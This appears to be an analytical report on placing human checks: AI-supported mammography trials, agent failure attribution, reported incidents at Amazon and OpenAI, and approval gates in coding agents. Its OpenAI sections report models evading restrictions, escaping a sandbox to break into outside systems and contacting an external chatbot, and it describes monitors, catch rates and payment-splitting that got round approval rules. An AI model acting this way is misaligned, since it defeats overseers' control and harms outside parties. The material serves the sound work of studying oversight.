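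Unavoidable interval cancers make the comparison in a randomised trial less sensitive, though they do not favour either group, since both should have about the same number. If the Swiss share applied to MASAI's control group, about 29 of its 93 interval cancers would have been visible on the mammogram. A 20% rise in all interval cancers, the trial's limit, is about 19 cases. If all 19 were visible ones, avoidable misses would have risen by about 64%, so the limit is less strict than it looks.

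The interval cancer count also leaves out any missed cancer that is still undiagnosed at the next screening. But it comes much closer to counting unnoticed errors than anything in the hospital incident databases. Unlike a planted-error test, it measures readers' performance on real cancers in everyday work.

### When radiologists choose for themselves

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was more than four times as large as MASAI but was not randomised. At 12 screening sites, each radiologist chose whether to read each mammogram in an AI-supported viewer or in ordinary software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other 201,079 women formed the control group. Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, so PRAIM tested AI support but not the removal of a reader.

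The AI tagged more than half of mammograms as "normal". Its "safety net" alerted radiologists if they cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The "normal" tag was already visible in the worklist when radiologists chose their software. Some read the normal cases in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while they were still collecting data, called it "severe selection bias" and changed their analysis plan. They weighted the results to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read each mammogram:

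| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (95% CI −6.5% to +1.7%) |

The study's counts allow a rough estimate of the effect of selection. Suppose the AI made no difference, so that radiologists in both groups found cancer at the control group's rates, which were much higher among other mammograms than among "normal" ones. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 5.2 per 1,000, 13% lower than the control group's 6.0, because it contained more "normal" mammograms.

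The recall result is more worrying because the adjustment reverses it. The AI group had fewer suspicious cases, so adjusting for the AI's tag alone would make that group's recall rate look even worse. The reversal must therefore come mainly from adjusting for the radiologists, presumably because those who used the AI most tended to recall more women anyway.

Eisemann and colleagues did this carefully. Adjusting for age and breast density as well changed little, and a placebo analysis, which should find no effect, found almost none. But they overstate their case by calling their findings "unbiased", because adjustment cannot remove bias from unrecorded reasons for choosing the AI viewer. In MASAI, the radiologists did not choose who was in which group, so their habits could not distort the comparison in this way. PRAIM makes it more plausible that AI support raises detection in other countries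 and with other software, but its investigators have not yet reported interval cancers.

### Removing the last human reader

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every case. A Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), let AI clear low-risk cases with no human reader, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The images of all 31,301 women also went through standard double reading in parallel. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the plan was for people to read only cases with a Transpara score above 7.

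The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (95% CI 6.6% to 24.4%). But recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), and the trial did not show that recall was acceptably close to that of standard reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly reports that it did, but also reports that recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven more recalls per 1,000 women for one more cancer found. The women who would face those recalls seem well placed to judge whether the extra detection is worth it.

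The parallel design shows which cancers one strategy found and the other missed. It cannot be used to compare their interval cancer rates, because a woman is treated if either strategy detects her cancer, so only cancers that both missed surface later. The main safety question is how many interval cancers fully automatic clearance would add.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated a similar policy using PRAIM's data by assuming that nobody read the mammograms tagged "normal". The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the control group's, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower. The only additional cancers missed would have been the 20 that radiologists in the AI group found among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal.

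That figure may be too low. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 normal-tagged mammograms, nearly twice the rate. Radiologists who saw the tag may have over-relied on it and looked less closely, and they did spend less time on those images. Selection could also explain the gap, as could chance, since the numbers are small. A simulation also can't count a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

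There is also no agreed way to decide which cases are safe to clear without a person. For this reason, *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for setting the threshold.

England is testing a more cautious change in a trial at 30 sites, which will assess whether AI can replace the second radiologist who reads each mammogram (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

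A risk score can also show where to add a check. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI picked out women who had a high risk of cancer despite a negative mammogram. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

### Why the result is hard to transfer

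MASAI changed several things at once. The AI group had fewer second readings, but its radiologists also saw risk scores and marks, and were told to recall the highest-risk women. Removing second readers may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the AI's marks may have helped radiologists find a greater number of others. A third group, with AI support and two radiologists for everyone, would have shown how much the second reader still adds. In another Swedish study, cited by Lyth and colleagues, AI with one radiologist found 261 cancers and AI with two found 269, which suggests that the second radiologist adds about 3%.

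Few organisations could run such a trial. It needed more than 100,000 women to observe 175 interval cancers, and the confidence interval still runs from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. Recruitment began in 2021 and the main result appeared in 2026. A company that processes a few thousand varied items a year and may never discover its errors could not copy this design.

The result also comes from only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0, in one part of Sweden. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. With the newer version, 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected scored 10, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers scoring 10 stayed at about 45%. An update can therefore change which women get a second radiologist even if the hospital keeps the same threshold.

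Moving a system to a new site can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers connected Google's mammography AI to 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, without letting it influence care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the data differed from the earlier test data. A hospital that adopts MASAI's rule should at least check what share of its own mammograms score 10, and keep counting interval cancers after each update.

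## Failure records of AI agents and the checkpoints added after incidents

AI agents carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Companies that use them often wait until something goes wrong and then add a check, instead of running a trial like MASAI. How well waiting works depends on what kind of record the failure leaves.

| Record | What gets a failure into it | Does it identify the step that went wrong? |
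|---|---|---|
| Public incident database | Usually press coverage | Rarely |
| Company post-mortem | The company decides to investigate and publish | Usually, for the incident it covers |
| Log of an agent's run | Software logs every run, good or bad | The step is in there, but somebody has to find it |

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes submissions from the public, most of them news stories. Editors group stories about the same event into one incident and record the date, who allegedly developed and deployed the system, and who suffered harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on news, but uses software to collect and sort the stories.

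An event is therefore unlikely to appear in either collection unless it interests a journalist. A chatbot from a famous company that harms a customer will probably be included, but the databases contain few near misses, such as a wrong figure that a colleague corrects before a report goes out. Hospital incident reports are also incomplete, but they do include near misses.

Neither collection has a standard field for the pipeline step where an error arose. Some entries in the AI Incident Database carry extra labels for the probable technical cause, but a journalist outside the company can rarely tell whether the error began in the data, in the model's output or with the person who approved it. The databases also don't count the times a system worked properly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. An FMEA team could use them to find kinds of harm it has forgotten, but they are little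 help in choosing between two steps of the same pipeline.

### Failure types in logs of agent runs

Logs are more promising because they include every step, whether or not anybody complained. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven systems in which several agents work together on tasks such as programming. Human experts read about 150 logs and built a list of failures from what they found. They refined the definitions of each failure until people labelling the same logs separately agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). An AI model then applied the definitions to all 1,642 logs, though its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

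The resulting list, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
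| Verification | About 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An earlier version of the paper gave the three shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, so they depend somewhat on which runs are included.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the categories to three places for human checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result. The instructions go with the largest category, but they don't necessarily need the most reviewers. The shares show how common each kind of failure was, not how harmful, and most of the tasks were benchmark problems, where a wrong answer hurts nobody. The categories also don't show where a person could have noticed the failure. For example, repeating steps counts as a design failure, but a reviewer reading the instructions might well not foresee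 it, and an automatic limit on repetition would be an easier remedy.

Some of the labelled behaviour may not cause failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to another set of agents and found that those using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps, the most common failure mode in MAST, in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Anyone using logs to place checkpoints should also label some successful runs, to see which behaviour is more common in failed runs.

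Cemri and colleagues provide better evidence about placement from a test in which they changed a system and measured the result. In ChatDev, whose agents play the roles of a software company's staff, they added a step that checks the program against the overall objective. The success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points. The new check was automatic, so the result doesn't show how many errors a person would catch at that point, but it does show that the system had been missing errors worth catching.

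### Finding the step that caused a failure

A list of failure types still leaves open where a particular run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give this question an exact meaning. Take a failed run and imagine replacing the action at step *t* with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones follow correctly. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake at *t* is a decisive error. A run can contain several, so the target is the earliest:

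t* = the smallest t at which correcting the action turns failure into success

Three experts applied this definition to the 184 failed logs in Who&When, which come from 127 systems. The work took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussion. An organisation with thousands of failed runs could not label them all by hand.

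Zhang and colleagues therefore asked AI models to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. Models given the whole log at once identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only about 9%. Models shown the log one step at a time identified the step in 14.2% of cases but the agent in only about 32%. The 53.5% and 14.2% figures come from different methods, although they attribute both to the best method in their abstract, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats this.

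Those results are for GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5, both with the step-by-step method and with a new method that maps how the agents' actions influenced one another. In the table, no model had access to the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Step, automatically designed teams | Agent, automatically designed teams | Step, hand-built system | Agent, hand-built system |
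|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 29.1% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15.3% | 26.0% | 8.8% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step (2026) | 42.4% | 54.4% | 25.9% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph (2026) | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The hand-built system is the more realistic test. Its logs run to as many as 130 steps, while those of the automatically designed teams have at most ten. On the hand-built system, the best 2026 method picks the wrong step about 70% of the time. The set is also small. The percentages are consistent with 58 logs, so the influence graph found the correct step in 17 logs and the simpler method in 15.

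Knowing roughly where an error occurred may be enough to place a checkpoint. *DeFA* (2026) reports that step-by-step methods find the exact step where the error occurred in 22% to 27% of the Who&When logs and come within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps is easy in a short log, though, and about two thirds of these logs have ten steps or fewer. In a ten-step log, a guess of step five is within three steps of seven of the ten steps. Zhang and colleagues left the short logs out of their own version of this measure for that reason.

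A method can also score well by learning where errors usually occur. If the decisive error is often at the second step, a program that always answers "step two" will often be right without using the rest of the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports accuracy as a gain over a baseline that uses only position. GPT-4o's 15.3% on the short logs was no better than random guessing, an even simpler baseline.

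A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the doubt about the labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers inserted one error into each of a large number of successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that failed as a result. Because the cause of each failure is known, the collection can be used to test software that investigates failures. But the developers chose which errors to insert, so counting them won't show where agents usually go wrong.

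For placing checkpoints, finding the overall pattern of errors matters more than diagnosing each run correctly. On the hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one with the most decisive errors, even though they often blamed the wrong agent in individual runs. This is encouraging, but it comes from one system with four agents in the comparison, and a method biased toward blaming the web-browsing agent would have passed the same test. A company could check for this bias by having experts label a random sample of its own logs.

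### Where an error starts, shows and does harm

The decisive step is usually not where anybody notices the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against blaming the last visible error, which confuses detecting a failure with explaining it. There is also a third place to consider, the step at which the error does harm. Suppose, as an illustration, that a company asks an agent to clear out old test data:

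| Step | What happens | Check it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent mistakes the live customer database for a test copy (the error starts) | A person confirms which database the agent will work on |
| 9 | The agent counts 40 times as many records as a test copy should hold (the error shows) | An automatic alarm pauses the run and calls a person |
| 14 | The agent deletes the database (the error does harm) | A person approves every deletion |

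The mistake is easiest to correct at step 3, but a check there stops only this mistake, and there may be dozens of other ways to delete the wrong thing. The check at step 14 covers all of them, but the reviewer may see only a request to delete "test data" and, after many such requests, may approve it out of habit. The check at step 9 takes up a reviewer's time only when there is a reason for it, but somebody has to know in advance what an odd count looks like. Sometimes the first visible sign comes after the harm, as when a customer complains, and a check there can only limit the damage.

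Who&When defines the error responsible for a failure as the earliest decisive one. A company that puts reviewers where a tool that uses this definition locates errors will therefore favour early checks, including at steps where a reviewer could not have recognised the mistake at the time. The experts who labelled the logs knew that the run had failed, but a reviewer at step 3, for example, would not know this. Before adding a check there, the company could test whether people can tell failed runs from successful ones by looking at only the first three steps.

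A check just before the harm seems the better choice when the possible harm is severe and few steps can cause it, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the cause. If almost any step could do damage, checking them all is impractical, and the company has to work on the causes.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, some customers of Amazon's online shop could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The Financial Times then reported that the company had called its retail engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the briefing note from that report. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius",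 meaning each one affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors.

According to the same reporting, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of e-commerce services, decided that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any change they had made with AI assistance. This would put a human checkpoint between writing a change and releasing it.

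Amazon gives a very different account. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. Amazon also said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company later narrowed or dropped, or the press may have misread an internal email. The public statements don't establish whether Amazon adopted this checkpoint, so it would be wrong to cite it as a company known to have done so.

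Reports of earlier outages conflict in the same way. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, took down part of the company's cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025 after deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon blamed people rather than the AI. According to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*, the company called the two December outages "extremely limited" and said that one affected a single service in parts of mainland China and the other affected nothing customers would see. Amazon has tended to describe such cases as access problems, meaning that somebody had given the tool too much permission.

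If the rule exists, its placement is questionable. It selects changes by the engineer's rank and use of AI tools, but the main concern in the briefing note was how much each incident affected. The rule would delay a junior engineer's AI-assisted change to an internal report but not a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to the checkout system. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the rule could have caught at most one of those discussed. And if the December trouble came from excessive permissions, removing the agent's permission to delete a live environment would have prevented it without taking up reviewers' time.

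If a department made 1,000 such changes a week and each took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 250 hours, enough to occupy more than six senior engineers full time. Amazon had announced 16,000 further job cuts that January. Reviewers under this pressure may check changes less carefully than the rule assumes.

The press reports appeared in the same week as the meeting, too early to include any results. Amazon denies having the rule, so it is unlikely to publish the rule's effects. It could measure them privately by comparing outages per thousand changes before and after, both for changes that need sign-off and for changes that don't. Because outages are rare and have many other causes, it would also need to plant some faults in changes awaiting review.

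### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI has published more about its own failures, so we can trace how one incident led to a check and what happened next. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, the model got around restrictions in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In some cases each action looked acceptable and only the sequence was a problem, so a reviewer approving actions one at a time could easily have missed the problem.

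OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether the work continues. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. This is a sensible test and more than most organisations do, but OpenAI gives no catch rate. The test also used failures the designers already knew about, much like the radiotherapy checklist study, which planted errors taken from the checklist's own risk analysis.

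In early July, OpenAI had to respond to a breach during a cybersecurity evaluation. Models that should have had no internet connection got out through an internal service for software packages and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. The other reason was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest category of cybersecurity risk, so the case rested partly on a forecast.

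The arrangement that followed is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A detailed account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the company divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outside users. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage:

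| Move | What changes | What OpenAI examines |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | The model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), how easy it is to monitor, and its behaviour in replays of recorded coding work |
| From staff use to release | Many more users and kinds of task, including users who want to do harm | Further safety tests, automated attacks, alerts from the period of staff use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

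These checkpoints come just before the possible harm increases. That placement makes sense here because people can't check each action during training. OpenAI mentions using 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and says that large numbers of training actions go ahead without individual review. The second review can also draw on records from the previous stage, because staff use produces alerts that no laboratory test would.

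OpenAI itself decides where these reviews go and what counts as passing. An internal safety advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Delays also hurt the company, so it has a reason to judge doubtful cases leniently. Outsiders could assess the reviews better if OpenAI published how many models each one had held back and why.

A later incident partly tested the checks on research. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a badly configured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The monitoring that OpenAI had expanded after July therefore detected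 a new kind of escape, and the main delay came after a person had the alert.

OpenAI now has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours if most of that time went on shutting down separate programs, but would have made little difference if it went on deciding whether to stop. The more important change may be that a job now stops automatically when the monitor detects an internet connection. A slow response then means lost computing time, whereas in September it gave the agent more time online.

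### New models, rare disasters and checks that stay forever

The OpenAI incidents are good evidence for learning from failures. The company's existing pre-deployment tests missed things that the long-running model then did in real use. Hospitals found similar gaps when they compared their risk analyses with incident reports. Real use produces situations that a team planning ahead doesn't think of, and once one is on record, it is hard to dismiss as far-fetched.

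Records of past failures are most useful while the pipeline stays the same. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that a fixed system tends to have only a few kinds of failure, which recur, and this would make old records a good guide. But companies replace their models often, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models have distinct patterns of failure even on the same systems. A checkpoint based on last year's incidents may therefore guard against mistakes the current model no longer makes. Running a new model on recorded tasks before switching to it, as OpenAI does with coding sessions, can reveal its failures sooner, but only for the kinds of task on record.

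Rare failures are a harder problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types and asked how many runs it would have taken to find them all. Fifty runs were enough for about 81% of the types and 500 for about 95%, but even 2,000 missed one occasionally. These figures cover only the types that turned up somewhere in the 3,211. If a type accounts for one failed run in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* failed runs is

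1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If a type of failure accounts for 1 in 10,000 failed runs, an archive of 3,211 failed runs has about a 27% chance of containing at least one example. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 30,000 failed runs. A company may therefore have a large archive with no example of the failure that would harm it most, so a clean record is weak evidence that no check is needed. For severe harms, the company has to rely on an analysis that starts from what could happen, such as FMEA or STPA.

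Logs also miss some failures. In the benchmarks, researchers know which runs failed because the tasks have known answers. *MAESTRO* notes that agents often finish with a wrong result and no error message. In ordinary work, nobody may notice, and the run stays in the archive as a success. Checking a random sample of apparently successful runs by hand is slow, but it is the only way to estimate how many actually failed.

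Incidents also tend to add checks without removing any. A failure gives managers a strong reason to add a reviewer, and usually a particular place to put one, but nothing comparable prompts them to remove one. If the checkpoint works, the failure stops happening, which looks the same as if the checkpoint had never been necessary. A manager who removes it will also be blamed if the failure returns, while the delay from keeping it is spread over everyone who waits for approval. OpenAI did adjust its session monitor to interrupt people less, but it had deliberately started with a cautious version and expected to loosen it.

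An organisation could counter this by setting a date to reconsider each new checkpoint. By then it should know how many real errors the reviewer has stopped, and it can plant a few errors to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention. If the reviewer misses them, the check isn't protecting anyone and should be redesigned or removed. If the reviewer catches them but has met almost no real errors, a change of model may have eliminated the original failure. Unless that failure would be catastrophic, the reviewer would probably be more useful at another step.

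## Approval gates in AI agents

An AI agent chooses many of its steps as it works, so developers can't place every checkpoint in advance. Instead, they write rules for when the agent must stop and ask a person, and they call each stop an approval gate.

### Who sets the gates

Vendors choose the default approval settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" since August. In this mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user.

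Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the rules for when Claude Code can act without asking the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which has more than 20 default rules on what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. Anthropic tuned the classifier to mistakes it had seen in its own use of the agent, so the default rules are based partly on past failures.

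An organisation's administrator can override the vendor by setting one default for all staff or by turning auto mode off. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

Users then add standing permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions, so Anthropic now requires more checking than some users chose.

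The person who finds approval requests annoying can often remove them just when they are most annoying. Anthropic also benefits from fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes.

### When the agent should ask

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a common rule as a formula, in which the agent asks for human approval if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists similar triggers and adds actions that involve sensitive data.

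*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold for the chance of success. Suppose the agent is right with probability *p*, a review costs *r* and an error costs *e*. Acting without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e, so asking is cheaper when

p < 1 − r/e

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the agent should ask for a review whenever its chance of success is below 95%. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 99.95%.

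This test fails if the agent misjudges its chance of success. For example, an agent that overestimates by three percentage points will judge a 93% chance to be 96% and go ahead, at an expected cost of $7 instead of $5.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *k*, asking prevents only that share of the expected loss, and the threshold becomes 1 − r/(k × e). This adjustment is not in the paper. In a test described below, Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate, the threshold in the $100 example falls from 95% to about 63%, and any request for approval between those two figures costs more than it saves.

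The irreversibility test depends on knowing what an action will do, which the command may not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. It looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The effect can also depend on the destination. Sending code to a team's private store is normal, but sending it to a public one leaks it, so Anthropic's classifier looks up which kind of store it is.

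Irreversibility alone is also too broad a test, because most sent emails are irreversible but harmless. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by possible damage as well. Its gate blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person for a decision.

Sorting an AI agent's actions by their consequences is error-prone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had an AI model classify tools this way using only their descriptions. When Yan simulated rules that banned one kind of action, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so error rates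 may be lower in ordinary use.

A cost limit needs to cover the running total of payments. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation in which splitting one payment into small pieces always got around the approval rule when the total had no limit and never did when it had one.

Checks triggered by low confidence, high cost or irreversibility can miss important errors. The first agent in Singh and Pawar's pipeline may confidently copy a wrong figure from a filing, in a step that costs almost nothing and that anyone could reverse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* suggests regular checks as well as checks before irreversible actions. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being right, an agent can take 13 steps and still have at least a 50% chance of making no errors. At 99% per step, it can take 68. The spacing between checks therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of each step, which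 few organisations have estimated.

### One research pipeline with seven sets of gates

A direct way to test the placement of approval gates is to run the same pipeline with gates in different places. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper, running it on ten machine-learning topics in each of seven modes.

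No people took part. A script supplied the expert's guidance, so the only measure of human effort is the number of interventions. Each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10 and counted as accepted at 5 or above.

| Where the script intervened | Interventions | Valid papers (of 10) | Mean quality of valid papers | Accepted papers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
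| Three fixed gates: literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Early only: literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Late only: analysis of results, first draft, final quality review | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| "CoPilot": all six early and late points, plus pauses when the system is uncertain | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
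| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which gives 50% for late intervention and 87.5% for CoPilot. The last column counts all ten topics, because a run that produces no paper has also failed. Liu and colleagues never ran the uncertainty pauses as a separate mode, so the experiment can't show what the pauses achieve alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that human help at a few well-chosen points beats both full automation and approval at every step. CoPilot had the best results, but this could be due to when the help was given, how much was given, or chance.

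The best evidence on where checkpoints should sit comes from the three modes with three interventions each. Their mean scores were 5.03, 4.28 and 5.08, and they produced five, three and three accepted papers. With ten runs per mode, differences this small mean little. The late-only runs also suggest how much results vary by chance. They worked just like the runs with no help until stage 14, and most invalid runs failed because the experiments before that stage had produced no usable measurements. Yet four late-only runs failed, compared with two runs with no help.

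CoPilot's lead of more than two points is harder to attribute to chance, but CoPilot also received more substantial help than the other modes. It combined the early and late guidance and added the uncertainty pauses. The number of interventions is unclear because the paper's table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for approval at every stage, while its text lists 19 and 29. CoPilot therefore took either about a quarter or about two thirds as many interventions as approval at every stage.

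Runs with approval at every stage scored two points lower than CoPilot runs, which is puzzling. Liu and colleagues state that each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so the every-stage runs should have had all of CoPilot's scheduled guidance plus some approvals. Liu and colleagues think the approvals added noise, but it seems at least as likely that CoPilot runs received extra help during their uncertainty pauses.

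A script did the reviewing, so differences between reviewers cannot explain the results. But the experiment also can't test the main worry about approval at every step, which is that a person will stop paying attention, because a script's reviews don't become less careful between stage 1 and stage 23.

A well-placed intervention helped on one topic, in which the system compared ways to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. Without help, the system got zeros for all eight methods and wrote a paper about them. The check for invented numbers passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements. In the CoPilot run, the guidance was to confirm that the methods gave different results, and the score rose from 4 to 8. But an automatic check had already flagged the identical results in the unassisted run, and the pipeline continued. If that warning had stopped the run, it might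 have worked as well as a person's intervention.

Both scores come from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality review, where the CoPilot script also intervenes. In a separate comparison on 25 topics, two AI reviewers graded only the experiments, and CoPilot had a much smaller advantage, scoring 0.648 against 0.596 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study gives some reason to think that expert guidance both early and late improves the papers, but it provides little evidence about the best position for a gate. A better test would have live researchers intervene the same number of times in every mode, repeat each run several times, and have outsiders grade the papers without knowing which mode produced them.

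### Where published agent loops ask for approval

In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) studied how people set up agents in practice by examining 50 published "loops", reusable instructions that specify an agent's goal, how it should check its work and when it should stop. Of these loops, 36% include human approval, mostly before actions that destroy something, change a live system, spend money or affect outsiders. Only one loop relies mainly on a person to check the work, while 70% rely mainly on automatic tests or fixed rules.

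This fits the irreversibility and cost tests. But Macedo coded one public catalogue alone and measured no outcomes, so the 36% shows how common gates are there, not how well they work. The other 64% of loops may do nothing dangerous, or some may lack a gate they need.

### Do reviewers review?

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August article. A careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe, so these rates alone don't show that users were careless.

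Anthropic therefore ran a planted-error test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's counts of the disagreements allow a fuller comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
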